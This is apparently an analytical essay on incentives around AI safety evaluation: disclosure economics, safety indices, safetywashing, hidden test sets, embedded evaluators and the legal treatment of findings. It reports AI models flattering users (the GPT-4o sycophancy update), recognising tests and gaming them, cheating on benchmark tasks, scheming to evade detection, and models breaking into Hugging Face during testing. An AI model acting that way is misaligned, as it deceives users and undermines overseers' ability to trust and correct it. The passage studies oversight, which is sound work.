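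Risk warnings describe losses, so they are a poor guide to how many customers a reputation for safety attracts. Lansing considers Anthropic's openness about danger good publicity, because it makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 developers on how much they disclose, provides some indirect evidence about business customers. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. Such customers may ask harder questions, or the three companies may have had fewer secrets worth keeping, since none was competing to build the most capable model.

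### Political backlash

Anthropic's safety positions can also make approval harder to get. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company warned investors that officials might investigate it, enforce rules against it but not against similar rivals, or treat it worse in government contracts and in visa decisions for its staff. Anthropic's list of open disputes with Washington included the possible return of the export controls that took Fable and Mythos off the market in June.

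Most of these warnings concern Anthropic's lobbying, political donations and public statements and have little to do with test results, but one bears directly on evaluation. Anthropic wrote that regulators had already used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than less transparent competitors face. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the company also warned that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

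These claims need some caution, because a company in conflict with the government benefits from saying it was punished for its honesty. The courts have not settled whether officials were retaliating. A district court ruled in August that they were, but in September a divided appeals panel upheld the supply chain label. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

Anthropic told investors that it expected to continue its political advocacy. But Mowshowitz, after a close reading of the filing, concluded that the company had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, partly to sound like a normal business. If he is right, the reason is that a safety measure that reduces revenue may impress the public but worry shareholders.

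### If everyone knows there is a result

Economists have studied when a seller will voluntarily reveal bad news. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, concluded that nearly every seller will disclose a result if buyers know the seller has it and the seller can prove what it is.

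Suppose that safety test scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and that buyers know every developer has a score. If buyers assumed that developers who didn't publish their scores had the average score of 50, every developer above 50 would publish. The remaining developers would then average 25, so buyers would lower their estimate to 25, and every developer above that would publish. The next estimate would be 12.5. This would continue until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing.

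Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) shows that the argument fails if publishing harms the developer. If the harm is equivalent to losing 10 points, for example because regulators then watch the developer more closely, it will publish only if its score minus 10 is higher than the score buyers assume a silent developer has. Developers with scores below 20 will stay silent. Their average score is 10, which is also what a developer with a score of 20 would have left after losing 10 points. Anthropic's warning about regulators suggests that this harm is real, and a company that expects more scrutiny than its rivals will need a higher score before it publishes.

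### If nobody knows whether there was a test

Buyers often do not know whether a developer ran a particular test. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) analyses this situation. A company that publishes no result may have a bad one or none at all, and it cannot prove that it has none. Buyers therefore rate it somewhere between a company with a bad result and a company with no result, which lets companies with bad results hide among those that never ran the test.

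Suppose again that scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, but that each developer has only a 50% chance of having a result. Let t be the score below which developers stay silent. The silent group then contains two kinds of developer:

- those without a result, who make up 0.5 of all developers and have an average quality of 50;
- those hiding a result, who make up 0.5 × t/100 and have an average quality of t/2.

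A developer with a score of exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so t must equal the average quality of the whole silent group:

t = (0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × t/100 × t/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × t/100)

This simplifies to t² + 200t − 10,000 = 0, and the positive solution is about 41.4. Developers publish only the results above that level.

Buyers credit a company that reports no result with 41, whether it is hiding a result or has none. Hidden results average about 21, so this benefits the companies that hide them, but it hurts the companies that have no result, whose models average 50. A company with nothing to hide therefore has a reason to want a way to prove which tests it ran.

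The threshold depends on how likely buyers think it is that a result exists:

| Chance that a result exists | Developers withhold results below | Share of silent developers hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 5% |
| 50% | 41 | 29% |
| 75% | 33 | 50% |
| 90% | 24 | 68% |
| 99% | 9 | 90% |

When testing is rare, a developer can hide almost any below-average result and few people will suspect it. As testing becomes normal, withholding results looks more suspicious and fewer results are worth hiding. A regulator can therefore improve disclosure just by making public which tests developers ran, even if it does not see the scores.

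The example also shows why a company concerned only with its reputation would want to test in secret. If it doesn't test, buyers credit it with 41. If it tests privately and publishes only a result above 41, its credit averages about 59. If it promises beforehand to publish whatever it finds, the average is 50. The promise is better for the company than not testing, but it earns about nine points less credit on average than testing privately and publishing selectively.

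### System cards that came late or never

Several developers released models in 2025 without the usual documents. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later. Before the card appeared, Google told the technology site TechCrunch that the release was experimental and that it had already done safety testing. Outsiders therefore knew that results existed, and by Grossman's and Milgrom's argument, they should have assumed the worst about them until the card was published. But the argument assumes that buyers notice when results are withheld, and most people who use a chatbot never look for its model card.

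OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a system card because the model was not at the frontier. The explanation was plausible, since OpenAI launched the more capable o3 in the same week with a system card. But outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had skipped the dangerous-capability tests on GPT-4.1 or had results it preferred not to publish, which makes this case closer to Dye's.

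xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 4 in July without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly, and xAI published a card in August. The criticism may have had some effect, though xAI could have been planning to publish anyway. In both xAI's case and Google's, the people who chose the model in its first weeks did so without the safety results.

Large developers should now release fewer models without any card, because California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, requires them to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. Their remaining choice is mainly what to include in it. Wan and colleagues found in 2025 that companies tended to disclose evaluations of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.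 Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and the image company Midjourney shared no information about their models' risks or what they did to reduce them.

Dye's problem therefore also arises within a system card. A card can have 200 pages of results and leave out the worst one without readers noticing, because they have no list of the tests the developer ran. Such a list would be easy to publish and would make any gap visible, and the company could still explain the innocent ones.

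### Costly signals and cheap ones

A signal of responsibility is convincing if a careless company would lose more than it gained by sending it. Michael Spence developed this idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973), using the example of a degree, which can show an employer that an applicant is able, because less able people find degrees harder to get.

Inviting an outside evaluator who is free to publish criticism can be evidence that a developer is careful. Suppose a developer gains goodwill worth 1 from the invitation and loses 3 if the evaluator publishes an adverse finding. A careful developer with a 10% chance of an adverse finding gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 on average. A careless developer with a 60% chance loses 0.8 on average, so it would rather not invite anyone. If developers can block publication, adverse findings no longer harm them, so both kinds of developer send invitations and outsiders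 learn nothing from the invitations. The pledges of September 2026 to admit outside evaluators will therefore be informative only if those evaluators can report what they find.

Delaying a release also costs money, but it costs a careless company about as much as a careful one. If a new model would add 10% to revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter level, a ten-day delay would cost about $180 million. Anthropic was much smaller at the time of its ten-day wait over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it still gave up some sales. A delay shows that the developer was willing to give up revenue for something, which might be safety, goodwill with officials or more time to fix an unfinished product. The evaluator's freedom to publish better distinguishes careful companies from careless ones, because publication does more harm to a company when there are more problems to find.

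A promise is weak evidence of responsibility when the company can withdraw it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do, which is reasonable because a careful company that stops alone may only hand the lead to a careless one. But if a company would lose 10 units of value by pausing and the condition has a 5% chance of being met, its expected loss from making the promise is only 0.5 units, so outsiders should give the promise correspondingly little credit.

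Evaluation is also weaker evidence of responsibility when it is compulsory. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that a White House body called the SI Force has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Before this requirement, hiring an auditor could suggest that a company was unusually careful. From January, having one will mostly show that the company met the deadline, and outsiders will have to look at which auditor it chose, on what terms, and with what results. Developers who wanted to stand out will lose a way to do so, but the public may well gain more from having every company audited.

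### Borrowing an evaluator's name

A developer can gain credit from an evaluator's name without making any false statement. If the developer mentions in a system card that a respected organisation tested the model, many readers will assume the organisation approved of it. They may also assume the organisation checked the developer's safety work as an auditor checks a company's accounts.

METR had to correct this impression in a statement on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site. It wrote that it "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to provide meaningful oversight, and acknowledged "some confusion" about whether it was an auditor or planned to become one. METR did not accuse any developer of causing the confusion, and outsiders could have caused it by using "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably.

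The difference between auditing and exploratory evaluation matters for reputation. An auditor checks a claim against a standard and states whether it holds, while an evaluator doing exploratory work need not reach a verdict. Both can be useful, but only an audit supports the inference that readers tend to make.

METR lost some control over what its name implied, and developers could benefit from this without doing anything improper. An evaluator can limit this problem by stating the purpose of its work prominently, as METR now does in its reports. Developers could reprint that statement next to the evaluator's name, but a developer that wanted only the credit would have little reason to, since the caveat makes the name less impressive.

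### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

Developers can also gain credit for safety by presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety, which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call safetywashing in their paper *Safetywashing*. They ran many models on standard capability benchmarks and combined each model's results into a single capability score. They then measured how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

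The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with popular misconceptions, and for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. A model that knows more will do better on both, whether or not its developer worked on honesty or ethics. On WMDP, which measures knowledge useful for making weapons, the correlation with safety was about −0.9, because more capable models also know more dangerous facts.

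The choice of scoring rule could greatly affect whether a more capable model also appears safer. Calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a correlation of about 0.95 with capability under one common measure and only about 0.2 under another. The first measure also rewards a model for getting more answers right, so a developer that picked it could report a safety improvement every time it released a more capable model.

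A benchmark with a high correlation can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer misconceptions is better for its users, whatever the cause. But the score gives little evidence about the developer's care. The figures also come from models that are long out of date, and the same benchmarks could give different correlations today.

Some of the same researchers later tried to separate honesty from accuracy. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first asked models in a neutral setting what they believed, then pressured them to assert something else. A model counted as lying if it contradicted its earlier answer. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A developer therefore cannot expect to do well on such a test merely by building a bigger model, so a good score is better evidence that the developer did some work on honesty.

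### Ranking the companies

Two regular indices grade companies directly. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published the fourth edition of its AI Safety Index in July 2026. It covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read evidence collected up to 3 June and gave letter grades from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, weighting the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged the experts' grades in each area, then averaged the six area grades.

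| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | D | F |
| xAI | F | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | F | D- | F |

The three leaders earned their best grades for sharing information and their worst for existential safety, which covers their plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. This gap partly reflects how the institute gathers evidence. It relies mainly on what companies publish or tell it in a survey. It cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor safety work from poor disclosure. A company that does good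 work but discloses little will get a low grade, and one that describes mediocre work well may get a better grade than it deserves.

The institute's own views also affect the index. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. These are only two of 37 indicators, and the experts could ignore them. Four others are sets of safety benchmarks, so safetywashing could affect the grades, but probably not by much.

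The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, measures only disclosure. The researchers check 100 indicators, such as whether a developer publishes its risk evaluations and whether outsiders could reproduce them. A developer gets the same point for disclosing an alarming result as for a reassuring one, so the index rewards candour more directly than a safety grade does.

In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM scored 95 out of 100, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The average was 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Part of the fall since 2024 may come from the new method, because the researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies. But some companies also stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in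 2024 but not in 2025.

### Whether ranking improves conduct

The best evidence that an index can change companies' behaviour comes from the transparency index's 2024 edition. The researchers asked developers to submit reports, and each company released new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Some developers set up internal processes to prepare these reports. The Future of Life Institute also obtained new material. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* that five leading companies had answered the institute's survey for the first time in the December 2025 edition.

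These are changes to companies' written policies, which are useful because outsiders can criticise them and catch a company breaking them. But the evidence that ranking makes companies act more safely is much weaker. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the 2026 safety index after publishing a more detailed safety framework, although it was among the four companies that had weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic kept first place despite this retreat. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the retreat as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

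A company can also stop taking part. xAI did not return the 2026 survey, for the first time since the index began, and fell from fourth place to seventh. The low rank may embarrass it, but a company loses little if its customers don't care about the index.

Wan and colleagues also found that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle of the transparency index. They suggest that large companies want to avoid especially low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. If so, an index can push the least transparent large companies to disclose more, but only until they reach the middle. A buyer who demanded particular disclosures before signing a contract could push them further.

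To find out whether ranking affects conduct, researchers would need evidence that companies do not write themselves, such as incident records or outside evaluators' findings. The 2026 safety index moved a little in this direction. The institute added an indicator for serious incidents and companies' responses to them, and asked each company to describe its financial and governance ties to its outside evaluators so that the experts could judge how independent those evaluators were.

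## Evaluation as a way to find and fix faults

Engineers learn little from a test the model passes. If the model answers 196 of 200 questions correctly, they have four failures to study, which may be too few to show a pattern. If it answers only 100 correctly, they can sort the other 100 by cause and start with the most common one. A developer that wants to improve its model should therefore look for tests the model fails. But its sales staff will not want to publish a score of 50% beside a rival's 98%, even if the rival's model took an easier test. An official may also ask why the company wants to sell a model that fails half its safety questions.

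Engineers also need to see each result separately. Suppose a model refuses 990 of 1,000 dangerous requests, and the ten it grants are the only ones in Welsh. The 99% refusal rate is good publicity, but the engineers need to know that the model granted every request in Welsh. Publishing that detail would tell attackers which language to use, and publishing the questions would let anyone train a model on them.

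Evaluations are also more useful early in training, when engineers who find a fault can change the training data. If they find it in the week before launch, the company can only add a filter, delay the launch or sell the model with the fault. Executives with a launch date to keep may still dislike early testing, because it gives colleagues time to find problems and argue for a delay.

Finally, staff must be free to write down bad news, since the person who finds a fault usually needs other people to fix it. If someone writes a memo saying that a model is unfit for release, it helps those people, but a regulator or a plaintiff may later use it against the company.

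### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company came to release the update.

OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning, using reward signals that score their answers. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI had said that it focused too much on short-term feedback.

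Two measures favoured launch. The model generally did well on OpenAI's fixed test questions on subjects such as maths, coding and personality. In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions of a product, the small group who tried the update seemed to like it. The evidence against launch came from expert testers who had spent time talking to the model. Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were more worried about its changed tone and style. None of them explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems, but its release checks did not test for it.

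OpenAI chose to launch the update rather than hold it back over a few people's impressions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and users' comments had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test had a weakness that OpenAI does not spell out in its account. The company had trained the model partly to earn more thumbs-up ratings, then used those ratings as one of its measures for comparing the versions. A good result could show that the training had achieved its aim, but not that the aim was sound. The expert testers were more useful because the company had not trained the model to please them.

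OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even small updates and their known limitations. Under the first promise, OpenAI could have to delay a product that users like because of a vague worry. Outsiders cannot easily tell how often OpenAI has kept that promise, since a launch that testers blocked may never become public.

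### Why one test cannot both teach and certify

A developer can train a model on the test questions it failed. The developer can also use a test to give others grounds to believe that a fault is gone, but not if the test reuses the questions the model was trained on.

In a hypothetical example, a model makes up sources in 30% of its answers to legal questions. An evaluator writes three sets of 200 such questions, shows the developer one set at the start, and keeps the other two hidden. The developer's engineers train the model on the questions it failed in the known set. Later they obtain the first hidden set and train the model on the questions it failed there too.

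| Answers with invented sources, out of 200 | Known set | First hidden set | Second hidden set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| After training on the known failures | 6 | 48 | 48 |
| After also training on the first hidden set | 6 | 5 | 40 |

After the first round of training, 54 failures disappear from the known set but only 12 from each set the model has not seen. So the training really fixed about 12 of the 54, and the model learned the answers to the rest. A law firm that saw only the score on the known set would expect invented sources in 3% of answers and would get them in 24%. After the second round, the first hidden set is no better evidence than the known one, and only the remaining hidden set shows the true rate of 20%.

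Training on failures is the purpose of looking for them, so the engineers did nothing wrong. If failures on the hidden sets had also fallen to six, the developer would have had good evidence that the fault was nearly gone. But a reader who sees only the known score can't tell a thorough repair from a superficial one.

Companies publish scores on tests of whether their models behave as intended, but *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game the tests.

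Hidden questions do not completely solve this. A model may recognise that it is being tested even if it has never seen the questions, and behave better than it would in use. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for scheming, warns that a deceptive model with this ability could seem harmless until after its release.

### The cost of separate tests

The usual remedy is to keep two tests, one for teaching and one for certifying. Engineers get full results from the teaching test and can train on whatever they find. The evaluator keeps the certifying test hidden, uses it rarely and reports little more than a total score. When the model fails the certifying test, the engineers therefore don't find out which questions it failed, which is when they most need to know. The evaluator can release the questions afterwards, but then has to write new ones before anyone can certify the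 repaired model.

The certifying test may also have to be large. In the example, failures on the hidden questions fell from 60 to 48. If the evaluator used a different set of 200 questions each time, chance alone could easily produce that difference, which has a 95% margin of error of about 17 failures. The evaluator would need about 860 questions in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 24%. At an invented price of $200 a question, each round would cost about $170,000, and a company that releases a new model every few months would need several rounds a year.

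Test questions are difficult to keep hidden when the model runs on the developer's computers, because the developer can record whatever the evaluator sends. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy for their tests just as developers need it for their models. Google DeepMind staff wrote that in one pilot "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). They expected this guarantee to matter most for cybersecurity tests and for tests by government bodies.

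The Frontier Model Forum (2025) lists confirming a company's safety claims and supplementing its expertise among the uses of outside assessments, and says these uses can be combined. One evaluator can do both, but should not rely on the same questions for each. Developers can be tempted to save money by using one outside test for everything.

### Testing before the model is finished

Outside evaluators often get a model late and for a short time. Some told Axios that they now had days instead of weeks, and often shared one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. Late testing also leaves little time to check whether fixes work. Britain's AI Security Institute could not properly run tests "to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration" for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026), so outsiders had to rely on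 OpenAI's claim that the safeguards worked.

UK AISI had considered this problem in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. One option was to do most of the testing on a "proxy", a similar model that is available earlier, though it acknowledged that how similar the proxy must be was unsettled. An early version may have one glaring fault that hides subtler ones, and later training can remove faults or add them. One answer is to test both early and late versions. Outside assessors of GPT-5 received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and the launch candidates, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). UK AISI has also argued for repeating tests after launch, for example when a developer connects a model to web search.

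Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model may be too late to detect scheming. A scheming model escapes detection if it misbehaves so selectively that its developers never catch it, and if they understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Partway through training, the model may still be clumsy or its reasoning easy to follow, so an evaluator might notice a tendency that is invisible in the final version.

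A developer's repairs can also hide evidence of faults. If engineers notice alarming reasoning in the model's chain of thought, they may train it on examples of better reasoning. Doing this once may be sensible, but doing it repeatedly selects for a model whose reasoning looks good, which Apollo says becomes hard to distinguish from training against the chain of thought directly. The conflict between teaching and certifying then extends over the whole training run, because every check that prompted a repair is weaker evidence that the finished model is safe.

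Apollo therefore wants outsiders to examine checkpoints, the training data, and a log of what the developer noticed and changed during training. Developers guard their training data closely, so Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently.

The case for early testing grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's models, on their own initiative, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during safety testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the final version could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". The incident shows that an unfinished model can do damage,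 but not that checkpoints reveal scheming that the finished model would hide. Apollo says it is very uncertain about that. It also plans to carry out such assessments, so it has an interest in persuading developers to allow them.

Apollo says its approach should not slow releases, because outsiders can study a training run as it happens instead of holding up the launch to test the final version. An alarming result could still delay the launch, but executives would hear about it earlier, when a delay would be easier to arrange.

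Apollo also doesn't expect developers to invite outsiders to help with debugging. A developer already looks hard for faults that spoil its product, and it knows its own systems better than any outsider does. It has less reason to look for faults that customers wouldn't notice, such as well-hidden scheming. So even a company that sincerely wants to find its models' faults may neglect the ones that matter most to everyone else.

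In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will check, among other things, whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' controls, and whether models do so when OpenAI uses them internally.

### Written findings in court

In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other. A memo showing that a company knew about a fault and didn't fix it can badly damage its defence. Company lawyers may therefore prefer few, vague memos, while engineers need many precise ones.

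One solution is for lawyers to commission the tests, because the law protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. But it does not protect the underlying facts. A company can also lose the protection by sharing the communications too widely, so the arrangement is safest when few engineers see the results.

Some companies have asked courts to protect candid self-criticism more generally. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured crew member wanted the minutes of a ship's safety committee, and a federal appeals court refused to treat them as privileged. The court reasoned that companies have enough incentive to hold such reviews without the privilege, especially to avoid lawsuits over unsafe conditions.

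Since 1996, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has protected the results of certain tests that lenders run on themselves to look for discrimination. Regulators and people suing a lender cannot use these results against it if it takes appropriate action to correct any violation it finds. The lender loses this protection if it voluntarily publishes the results or cites them in its own defence. A similar law for AI would encourage developers to look for faults and fix them, but would also give them a legal reason not to publish what they found.

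The US Environmental Protection Agency rewards disclosure instead. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it reports it within 21 days, generally fixes it within 60, and meets some other conditions. A similar policy for AI would serve a developer's need for approval better than secrecy would, but the EPA's policy doesn't stop private lawsuits.

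"Safe harbour" proposals in AI may differ in whom they protect. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer offered comprehensive protection to outside researchers acting in good faith, and it recommends a safe harbour for them. This would protect researchers from the company but not the company's own test records from a court.

Avoiding tests also carries legal risk, because a company that never looked for a fault can lose in court if a reasonable developer would have looked. Records showing that staff found a fault and promptly fixed it are good evidence of care. The greatest legal risk comes from a fault that staff wrote down and the company did not fix.

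### What companies did with outsiders' findings

Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence that developers act on what outside evaluators find. Harvard's Belfer Center published their study, *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, in November 2026. The study covers reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

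| Stage of the study | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Separate findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings with no adequate public response | 154 (86.0%) |
| Of these, findings with an adequate public response | 25 (14.0%) |

The researchers counted a finding as adverse only if it was an empirical result and pointed to a possible hazard that was credible under the developers' own published safety frameworks. This makes the results harder for developers to dismiss, because the hazards are judged by their own standards. The researchers set the criteria for significant risk in advance.

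An adequate response had to be proportionate to the finding. It had to describe a specific remedy, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access, and explicitly connect that remedy to the finding. Anthropic's public answer to Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 is a good example, but Anthropic wrote it after the government had forced the product off the market, and most evaluators don't have that power.

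The study's main limit is that a company may fix a fault, or remove it from its next model, without publishing the fix or crediting the person who found the fault. It may have decent reasons for staying silent, such as not wanting to draw attackers' attention to a weakness or fearing a lawsuit if it admits the fault. The 86% is therefore the share of findings without a suitable public response, and the share that companies ignored could be much lower.

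Unreported repairs would have to be very common to change the overall result. If companies had secretly addressed half of the 154 findings, 77 would remain, or 43% of the significant ones. The share would fall below 20% only if they had secretly addressed more than three quarters of the 154. That is possible, but outsiders can't check it, and a repair that nobody can confirm doesn't help a customer decide whether to trust a model. The count could also overstate how many findings companies addressed, since a remedy they described may not have worked.

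Governments did not respond much more often. The paper found that 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%) had some documented influence on policy, and only one led to binding action.

The results fit developers' incentives well, because a published response mainly helps outsiders, while the developer's engineers can learn from a finding whether or not the company mentions it. The study is therefore better evidence of how developers treat evaluation as a public duty than of how much they learn from it.

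### Duties to respond

Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They concluded that AI needs similar formal arrangements to give evaluators access, make companies respond and fix faults, and ensure that someone verifies the repairs and follows up. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, financial statements or the food supply. The two works are not fully independent, because Casper contributed to both.

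American transport law includes examples of such duties. A carmaker that determines one of its vehicles has a safety defect must tell the federal regulator within five working days, then notify owners and generally repair the defect for free. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, cannot order changes. But when it sends a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must accept or refuse it in writing within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal.

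AI developers mostly write their own rules about how to respond, and many of these rules are vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The commitments were often too unclear for outsiders to predict what a company would do or to check later whether it had kept them. A company that copied the best practice from each of its rivals would have scored 54%, so developers could improve a lot by using practices that already exist.

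An Illinois law, SB 315, will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028 and publish summaries of the audits. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the law's requirements. This differs from a duty for developers to answer each adverse finding from any competent evaluator.

Other proposals come closer. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) suggests that an evaluator send its full findings to both the company and an oversight body, which could then enforce any corrective action. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* calls for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to raise serious findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that even evaluators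 inside the company may achieve little if their findings don't affect its decisions.

A duty to respond publicly to every fault it finds gives a company a reason to look less hard, just as a carmaker may be slow to determine that something is a defect. This risk is smaller when the duty applies to faults found by outsiders whom the company cannot stop from looking. The law also makes it easier for people to be candid with the transportation board, because courts may not use the board's accident reports as evidence in claims for damages, although they may use investigators' factual reports. A similar body for AI could study an incident and demand a written answer from the developer, and anyone harmed could still sue using other evidence.

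## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Requiring a developer to answer outside findings has little effect if it can choose evaluators who will find little. The developer usually chooses who evaluates a model before release, and its four aims favor different evaluators. To get approval, a company will prefer a lenient evaluator, or at least a familiar one whose methods it can prepare for. For its reputation, it needs a famous evaluator known for strictness. Its engineers want whoever knows most about the fault that worries them, even if customers don't know that person. Its sales staff want someone who runs the same tests on rival models and publishes comparable scores.

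A developer can avoid some of these problems by working with several evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Together they cover more expertise and more audiences than any one of them could. But the developer can then give the most publicity to whichever evaluator's results it likes best.

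### Pressure without instructions

A developer can change the findings it receives through its choice of evaluator, even if every evaluator reports honestly. Suppose that half the evaluators in a large pool are strict and report a problem in 60% of models, while the lenient half report a problem in 20%. The developer rehires its evaluator after a clean result and picks a replacement at random from the pool after a bad one.

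After each test, a strict evaluator has a 30% chance of being replaced by a lenient one (0.6 × 0.5), and a lenient evaluator has a 10% chance of being replaced by a strict one (0.2 × 0.5). In the long run, the developer will have a lenient evaluator three quarters of the time. It will hear of problems in 30% of its models, compared with 40% if it picked an evaluator at random each time. The developer may sincerely believe that it dropped evaluators for raising false alarms, and sometimes that will be true.

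An evaluator that wants the developer to hire it again may describe a borderline result more gently. It could do so without falsifying anything, because AI test results can depend heavily on how they are scored. METR's time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted the model's cheating.

An evaluator that refuses a fee still faces pressure, because it needs the developer to keep giving it access to unreleased models. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff for the job.

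An evaluator has a reputation to protect, since donors and other clients might leave if a model it had cleared went on to cause harm. This risk restrains evaluators most when outsiders can find out that they were wrong, which is often difficult. An experiment on pollution auditors shows how inaccurate reports can be when nobody checks them.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

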